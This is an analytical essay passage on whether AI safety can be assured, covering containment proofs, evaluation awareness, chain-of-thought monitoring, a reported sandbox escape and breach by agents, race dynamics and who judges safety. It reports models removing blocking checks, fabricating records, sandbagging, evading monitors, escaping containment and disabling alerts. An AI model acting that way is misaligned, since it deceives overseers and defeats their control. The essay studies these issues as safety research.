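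$$\text{HaltHarm}(T,I)\ \text{harms people} \iff T(I)\ \text{stops}$$

A perfect checker for harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so anyone trying to contain it would need this impossible checker. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines arguments from several fields in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) to make the broader claim that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

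The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act in all other cases. A cautious checker could instead block anything it can't show to be safe, including some harmless programs. Airport security staff, for example, can't identify the contents of every possible bag, so they refuse the ones they can't see into.

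Engineers can also choose which program to build. Nobody can write a checker that works for all programs, but the seL4 researchers designed one program with a proof in mind. Busy beavers, which Alfonseca and colleagues mention, illustrate the difference between checking all programs and checking particular ones. A busy beaver is a very small program that runs for as long as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify all of them. About 40 candidates with five internal states were unresolved in 2016, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled them all with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case remains open, and whether some of those programs stop depends on unsolved problems in mathematics.

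Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would be useful only if it could run any program and take in the state of the whole world. Their theorem doesn't establish this claim about usefulness. For example, a system could still be useful if it searched freely for a new medicine but could output only a chemical formula and evidence that people could check. They also point out that people already run billions of programs without a guarantee of absolute safety, which suggests that the theorem applies to a photo editor as much as to a superintelligence.

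Neither side has finished its argument. Yampolskiy and those who agree with him would have to show that people can't check any superintelligence worth building. Supporters of guaranteed safety would have to build a checkable system that does valuable work among people, give it a specification that excludes the dangers people care about, and keep it competitive with unchecked systems. A narrower proof might be easier, such as one showing that an AI's computers lose power whenever someone presses a switch. But that proof wouldn't cover an AI that persuaded people not to press it.

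### What testing can establish

Until someone provides a proof, developers depend on observation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, states that nobody can put a model in every situation it might encounter, so the company relies on proxies: fixed sets of tests, observation during training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

A failed test is strong evidence, because it shows that the model can misbehave in at least one situation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. Because the agents deliberately looked for misbehaviour, the results cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use. A passed test is weaker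 evidence, even when repeated many times, unless the model behaves in the test as it would in real work.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help because it doesn't depend on the model's answers. The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity during two kinds of behaviour, such as answering honestly and lying, and train a small program to recognise the difference. They can then run the probe while the model works. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses such probes to check internal activity at every token a monitored model produces, and sends anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

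A probe can detect a lie that the model never mentions in its written reasoning. But researchers have to train the probe on examples, so it may miss a kind of deception they didn't think to include. A more ambitious form of interpretability would explain how a model reaches its decisions, and could show that some harmful behaviour was impossible. Nobody can yet do this for a whole frontier model, so when a probe detects nothing, that is evidence only that the model isn't doing what the probe was trained to detect.

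The third source of evidence, a model's written chain of thought, is the easiest for people to use because it is mostly in ordinary language. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended that developers monitor it, but warned that it might not stay readable (reported in Crouse, 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*).

### Models that recognise tests

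In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six models behaved in a test and in real use. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings, and the real cases were similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. References to being tested appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

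Infobae reports that all six models heeded warnings less often when they suspected a test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although most people would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

This is probably because many of them misunderstood the test. Some concluded correctly that the researchers were testing whether they would respect the warning, and these attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Others concluded that the researchers had planted the warning as a trick to test whether they would ignore malicious instructions, and these attempts succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

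In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to follow written rules against deception. The share of tests in which the models took covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini and from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models took more covert actions when the researchers edited their reasoning to remove statements that this was a test, and fewer when the researchers added such statements. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving well because they thought they were being tested.

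Together these studies make the problem harder than it would be if models always behaved better in tests. A developer who knew that tests made models look, for example, twice as safe as they were could correct for it. But if the error depends on what each model infers about each test, its direction can change from one test to the next, and no standard correction will work. Developers could still use test scores to compare models, since models that scored higher in the 2026 study's test also tended to behave better in real use. They could not use the scores to estimate how often any of the models would fail.

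More realistic tests would help for a time. But OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistencies, so a setting that seemed realistic to one may be obviously artificial to the next. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's Astra when the model reasoned at length. This figure can't be compared directly with the results of the 2026 study, which used a different test. Both could undercount awareness if they include only what a model writes down, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

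### Astra and the loss of monitorability

In March 2026, OpenAI reported the results of giving 13 reasoning models simple instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, reports that the models mostly failed to follow them. This is encouraging, because a model that can't keep a particular word out of its reasoning should also find it difficult to keep a plan out.

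Six months later, OpenAI released Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. The technology site Sify reports that OpenAI attributed this to Astra's greater control over its own reasoning. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation or carried out sabotage without the monitors detecting it.

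The test conditions and other results make these findings less alarming. OpenAI's researchers had told Astra to evade the monitors, so the tests measured whether it could, and gave little indication of whether it would do so without being told to. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and reported no sign of Astra hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra's ability to evade monitors seemed largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

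Even so, the change weakens any safety case that relies on reading a model's chain of thought. A clean chain of thought is good evidence that a model isn't planning anything harmful only if the model can't hide its reasoning. Once it can, a dishonest model can produce the same clean record as an honest one, and the developer has to rely on the model's good intentions, which the monitoring was supposed to check.

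Monitoring a model's actions could partly replace monitoring its reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra is easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor sees only what the model does. But written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, whereas actions may reveal it only once the damage has begun. This delay matters a great deal when nobody can reverse the action, unlike a bad edit to a file that someone can restore. Future designs could make reasoning even harder to read. Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety group Redwood Research, warned that monitoring could fail completely if developers let models do much more of their thinking in internal numbers that the models feed back into themselves without turning them into text.

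### Tests that models have outgrown

An inability argument requires a test hard enough for the model to fail. METR tries to provide one by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower limit on its ability, but a developer who wants to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit.

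METR could write longer tasks, but to establish that a task takes a skilled person a month, somebody has to spend about a month doing it. A reliable estimate needs many such tasks and several people for each. If models improved faster than researchers could write and time the tasks, the test would be out of date before anyone used it.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

All stepwise proposals assume that people can learn about a stronger system from a weaker one. OpenAI relied on this assumption in August 2026 when, by its own account, it kept its largest training run on hold and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. This is sensible because a fault in a small run takes fewer resources to find and will often appear in the large one too. It is harder to infer from a fault-free small run that the large one will also be free of faults.

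Developers can often forecast a larger model's perplexity from the results of smaller ones. But nobody foresaw which abilities would come with which perplexity scores, so a developer could forecast the score correctly and still be surprised by what the model can do.

More capable models are not necessarily better behaved. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than the model it was meant to replace. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers gave a model safety training and then trained it further for performance alone, after which its rate of deception rose again. They also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage and tried to remove that goal through training. The goal seemed to disappear, but certain prompts brought it back.

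The change between March and September 2026 is the clearest example of evidence that did not carry over to another model. A safety case written for Astra in the spring could have cited 13 models that could not control their reasoning, but it would have been wrong to conclude the same about Astra. OpenAI warns that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough for a more capable one, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*.

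How well evidence from one model applies to the next probably depends on the kind of claim. If a developer finds that a training method makes models more honest and understands why, it has some reason to expect the method to work on the next model, and it can check whether the explanation still applies. A finding that a model cannot do something is much less likely to hold, because the next model is built to do more. Evidence about containment lies somewhere in between. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems, and the models found several weaknesses. This is a better test than asking human experts alone, but it shows only how the barriers perform against OpenAI's current models, and the company wants to use the barriers to contain the next one.

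### A prediction that failed

A developer who puts a model in a sandbox is predicting that it will stay there. That prediction failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how so many would act together.

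A second safeguard adds protection only if it covers the same model at the same time as the first. Monitoring should have been that second safeguard, but OpenAI had concentrated it on other work. Before the incident, Campus Technology reports, the company mostly monitored its most important reinforcement learning runs and staff use of its frontier models. It did not monitor every task in which a model could use tools.

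After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two leading developers had therefore overestimated how well they could contain models that people could still shut down afterwards.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had responded to such an alert, they might have prevented the attack. The replay is weak evidence about future incidents, though, because OpenAI built the system after learning what had happened in this one.

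An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A member of staff began to review the alert three minutes later. Detection worked this time, but containment failed again, weeks after the company had strengthened it. These results support only the modest claim that OpenAI can now notice some escapes quickly enough to respond. Detection that takes 15 minutes would not be enough against a system that could do irreversible damage in that time.

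Monitoring can also fail without an attempt to defeat it. Infobae describes an agent inside OpenAI that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the chat service the company uses. The agent took this to include the alerts. A test for scheming might not have found this fault.

### AI that helps to check AI

The most hopeful possibility is that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up other work. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's auditing agents already do part of this research, and the company expects models to take over most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. Experienced human testers are scarce, but many agents can search for faults day and night.

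How far people can trust automated research depends on the kind of finding. If an AI reports that another model fabricates records, people can repeat the experiment, but if it reports that it searched thoroughly and found nothing, they have to trust its skill and honesty. Automated research can therefore show convincingly that a system is unsafe, but is less useful for showing that one is safe. Proofs are an exception, since a simple program can check them even when a very complicated AI wrote them. This is partly why Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make formal verification easier.

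Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this help will come fast enough to keep up with a possible acceleration in building more capable models. This matters for policy because a short delay could produce a lot of evidence if safety research accelerates at least as much as capability research. If safety research falls behind, each delay would have to be longer than the last.

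Developers can also iterate badly. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi discusses an internal model that OpenAI had taken offline because it kept getting round its restrictions to complete tasks. He argues that repeatedly building and correcting models can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying cause. If they only patch symptoms, they will see fewer failures while the cause remains.

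### What would count as a pass

A developer that decides what its results mean after seeing them can usually find a reason to continue. The remedy, common in medical research, is to register predictions in advance. Before training a model, the developer would tell an outside body what it expects to find and which results would prove it wrong.

| Prediction registered before training | Who checks it | Result that stops the run |
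|---|---|---|
| The model's score at predicting text will stay within a stated range at each checkpoint | Assessors using their own private text | The model is more capable than the range allows |
| The model will recognise no more than 5% of new, realistic tests | Assessors who write the tests after the prediction | It recognises more |
| Monitors will catch at least 99% of the violations that assessors plant | Assessors who choose the violations | They catch fewer |
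| The strongest existing models will not escape the training environment in a month of trying | An outside team directing those models | Any escape |

The September guidelines, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, provide some of the necessary procedures. Besides the written safety argument and the automatic pauses, they recommend keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The leaders who approve a run should also answer for it in their performance reviews, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. These rules would make failures harder to ignore, and they would be more effective if the company also had to state publicly, before the run, what it expected to happen.

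Independent replication is harder for AI than for most sciences because almost nobody but the developer can afford to retrain a frontier model, but outsiders can repeat the measurements. thezvi describes an early attempt: six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the first claim is about causes and the other three are about what people can observe, a failure of one would help to show where the argument went wrong. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

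A failed test must also have consequences that the developer cannot avoid by trying again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer makes a small change after each failure and repeats the test, the chance that an unsafe model passes within ten attempts is about 40 per cent ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Training the model on the failed test would be worse, since it might learn to pass without becoming safer. After a failure, the developer should therefore have to explain the cause and submit the model to a test that the developer has not seen.

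Over several models, registered predictions would also show how well a developer understands its own systems. If it made 20 predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, about two should turn out wrong. If the predictions were independent, a well-calibrated developer would get six or more wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, so a developer with that record would clearly be overconfident. A good record would be a reason to allow another step of similar size. It would be much weaker evidence about the first system able to escape human control permanently, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the step to such a system differs from all the earlier ones.

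## Whether the condition works when rivals do not accept it

The race objection is that a developer that submits to outside tests, and stops when it fails them, will fall behind competitors that do neither. The most powerful systems would then come from the least careful companies, and the world might be no safer. The objection applies to a ban on superintelligence as much as to stepwise safeguards, because neither restrains a country that rejects it.

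### Two laboratories

In an invented example, two laboratories are each building a powerful system. Each has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it goes ahead without assurance, and a 1 per cent chance if it obtains assurance first. If $a$ and $b$ are the two laboratories' risks and they are independent, then

$$\text{total risk} = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

| Who requires assurance | Calculation | Total risk |
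|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 | 9.8% |
| One | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 | 6.0% |
| Both | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 | 2.0% |

One laboratory's caution lowers the risk by nearly four percentage points even though its rival changes nothing, so caution can still be useful when a rival is careless.

For the objection to succeed, the rival also has to become more dangerous in response. It might win the careful laboratory's customers and investors, build a more powerful system sooner, and test it less. The benefit of one-sided caution disappears when the rival's own risk, $b$, satisfies

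$$1-0.99\,(1-b)=0.0975 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b\approx 0.088$$

If the rival's risk rises from 5 per cent to more than 8.8 per cent, the world is worse off than if neither laboratory had been careful. If it rises to 12 per cent, the total risk would be about 13 per cent.

But the rival might also become safer. A company that is in front may feel less need to hurry, or it may copy the careful one. If the rival's risk fell to 3 per cent, the total would be 4 per cent. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. So the objection depends on how rivals respond, which may change when safeguards become expensive.

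### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this language from the next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was the race objection. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

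When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation that considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

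Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned many of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
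- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then delay until it at least matches their precautions.

Neither promise covers the situation in the race objection, where a competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait mainly when waiting would disadvantage it least. The promises may already be relevant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the appendix on competitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company said in the autumn it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

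The old pledge was less firm than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote, included from the second version of the policy on, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They say that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. People still dispute what the company had promised. One participant in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which promised to delay development "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too.

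Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have been a credible alarm, and that publishing a worrying report but releasing the model anyway will attract much less attention. They fear that other companies will weaken their promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse. But they conclude that admitting the constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because this could have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi likewise appreciates the honesty but describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

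Their most awkward criticism for Anthropic is that the company should have pushed harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem. Amodei's call for a federal law, nine months after the change, partly answers this criticism.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework, which predates Anthropic's policy change, lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival does not match them. One condition is that OpenAI keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

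That condition is weaker than it sounds. In the example, OpenAI could let its own risk rise from 1 to 4 per cent and still be safer than a rival at 5 per cent, but the total risk would rise from 6 to 8.8 per cent. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk should prevent this, if the company can measure risk well enough to notice the increase.

The clause is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make a pathogen, people can get that help from the rival, so OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide it. But a rival losing control of its system does not make OpenAI any less likely to lose control of its own.

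### How much delay a lead could absorb

A developer that is ahead can wait for a while without losing first place, but estimates of how long are rough. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the best openly available models only months behind the best closed ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap but gives no figure. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

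The table shows what would remain of three possible leads if the leader stopped and its rival continued at its usual speed.

| Lead at the start | After a 6-week delay | After a 90-day delay | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 weeks | Almost none | 9 months behind |
| 6 months | 20 weeks | 13 weeks | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 46 weeks | 39 weeks | None |

A company with a three-month lead could stay ahead after one six-week postponement like Anthropic's recent one, but not after three. If a company produced a new generation every six months and waited 60 to 90 days each time, as Amodei proposes for the industry, it could lose four to six months a year to a rival that did not wait.

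The table probably overstates the loss when rivals depend on the leader. A company that copies the leader's published methods, or trains its models on the answers of the leader's models, will slow down when the leader has nothing new to copy. The loss also depends on who waits. A company that stops alone risks losing its place to another American company within months. If all the American companies stopped together, the relevant lead would be their lead over China, which could be longer.

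Companies sometimes slow down without an agreement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. New shareholders might have preferred speed. The company has also held back general releases of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse. Competition therefore leaves room for some caution, but on these estimates only for weeks or months. A developer that needed several years to understand its systems could not get that much time from its lead alone.

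### What rivals would have to agree

If two rivals promised to wait, each would want to know that the other was waiting. They would need a limit that both could measure, a way to find large computing sites, inspections of what happened there, and an agreed response to breaches.

Perplexity is the most developed proposal for a shared measurement, but it still has no initial limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also did not say who would check that laboratories followed a limit, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

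Computing sites are probably the easiest part of AI development to find. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, so records of chip sales and power use would reveal many of the sites that could host them. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are being used for, because a company can serve customers with them one week and train a model the next. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

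Inspectors would therefore need records of the work, and perhaps access to the models. Both sides would worry that the inspectors might steal a model or the methods behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit outside evaluators they have chosen themselves, which is very different from American and Chinese companies admitting each other's inspectors.

A country that breaches the agreement could lose access to chips, or the other side could be permitted to resume development. Permission to resume works only if somebody discovers the breach in time. A country with a six-month lead that discovers cheating after one month can resume with most of its lead intact, but if discovery takes a year, the cheater may already be ahead. An agreement can therefore tolerate some cheating if inspectors find it before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

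### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

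Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a first-day count in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously absent, and a pact among the other companies would leave it free to continue.

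Dean Ball, who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence and now works at OpenAI, also signed. He thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, expected antitrust problems, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. This is one reason for companies to want a government involved. But in September, a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, urged the laboratories to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately.

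Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the employees had understated the danger. He objected that security measures and oversight would be useless once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, tools for pacing development would help only if governments used them before that point.

The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies take the race seriously. In it, people in a position to know also admit that the tools for mutual compliance did not exist in July.

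### The US-China dialogue

Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

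The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help them agree on a measurable limit on development. But neither his description nor the September announcements included such a limit, penalties for exceeding it, or inspections.

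Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into another country's computers might qualify. McGuire thought relations between the countries might not allow much more than the September results.

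Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Such controls may preserve the American lead, which would leave more time for caution, but they also give China less reason to open its computing sites to inspectors.

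### A shared danger as a reason to agree

Supporters of an agreement reply that rivals don't have to trust or like each other, because a catastrophe would harm them all. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, feared a race in which "we will all lose together". In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard jointly against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

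The two-laboratory example shows when this reply works. A laboratory that abandons assurance adds about four percentage points to the total risk, whatever its rival does. In return, it gains an advantage over a careful rival or avoids falling behind a careless one. If its leaders would accept six points of extra risk for that benefit, they will race regardless of what the rival does. If both laboratories reason this way, they face a 9.8 per cent risk instead of 2 per cent, and neither gets ahead. Axios calls the real situation a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. But if the leaders of both would accept at most two points, each laboratory does better by being careful, even without an agreement.

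So a shared danger can stop a race by itself, but only if the people in charge believe it is large enough. If they think racing adds 0.4 points of risk instead of four, a much smaller advantage will tempt them to race. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

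An agreement can deter cheating if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If leaders would accept six points of risk for the advantage and know that racing adds four, they still gain the equivalent of two points by cheating. A penalty they consider worse than two points of risk would deter them if inspectors always caught cheats. If inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to be worse than four points.

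The United States and the Soviet Union managed something similar despite their hostility. They agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. But they took another 24 years to sign a treaty that let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and missiles are much easier to count than the uses of a computer chip. If the employees are right that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, the United States and China have far less time than that to get from a hotline to inspections.

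## Who decides that the condition has been met

Whether the condition comes from a treaty, a law or a company's own policy, somebody has to decide if the evidence is good enough. That could be the developer, an auditor the developer pays, a public regulator, or the public through its elected representatives.

| Judge | Access to evidence | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Power to stop a project |
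|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Knows the system best | Profits from going ahead | Complete, if it chooses to use it |
| Auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract allows | Can be high, but few such people exist | Wants the developer to hire it again | None, unless a law makes its approval a condition |
| Public regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often lower, because companies pay more | Political pressure, and staff who hope to work in the industry | Strong, if the law grants it |
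| Public, through its representatives | Mostly what the others publish | Low on technical questions | Parties need donors, and foreigners and future people have no vote | Strongest, but slow |

Different judges are suited to different questions. Whether a model can escape a sandbox is a technical question, but an engineer's opinion on whether better medicine justifies a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster deserves no more weight than anyone else's. A legislature could therefore set the acceptable risk, while developers produce the evidence, auditors challenge it and a regulator rules on it. At present, developers do most of this themselves.

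### The developer as judge

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, the company considers, among other things, whether a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It then judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If not, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added more safeguards.

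Some of these rules are cautious. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and it records the conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. But OpenAI also defines the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether the standard has been met. Its framework gives no probability for an "acceptable" risk, and it allows but does not require the company to consult outside experts.

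Caution doesn't always cost a developer money. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a six-week delay to its next model, WPXI reports. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay costs far less than abandoning a model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that is short of staff or knowledge can let the manufacturer do part of the review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017, by authorising some Boeing employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

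The aircraft had a new program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor, only one of which was used at a time, indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing made the program about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not know. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten, a delay he considered catastrophic. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about that result, and that nobody told the agency.

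In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for a similar reason, killing 157.

Delegation failed partly because the employees who checked Boeing's work still depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Delegation also left the FAA without the knowledge to ask the right questions. But it doesn't explain why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. By then the FAA had the evidence and the legal power to ground the fleet, but it judged the risk tolerable for a few months.

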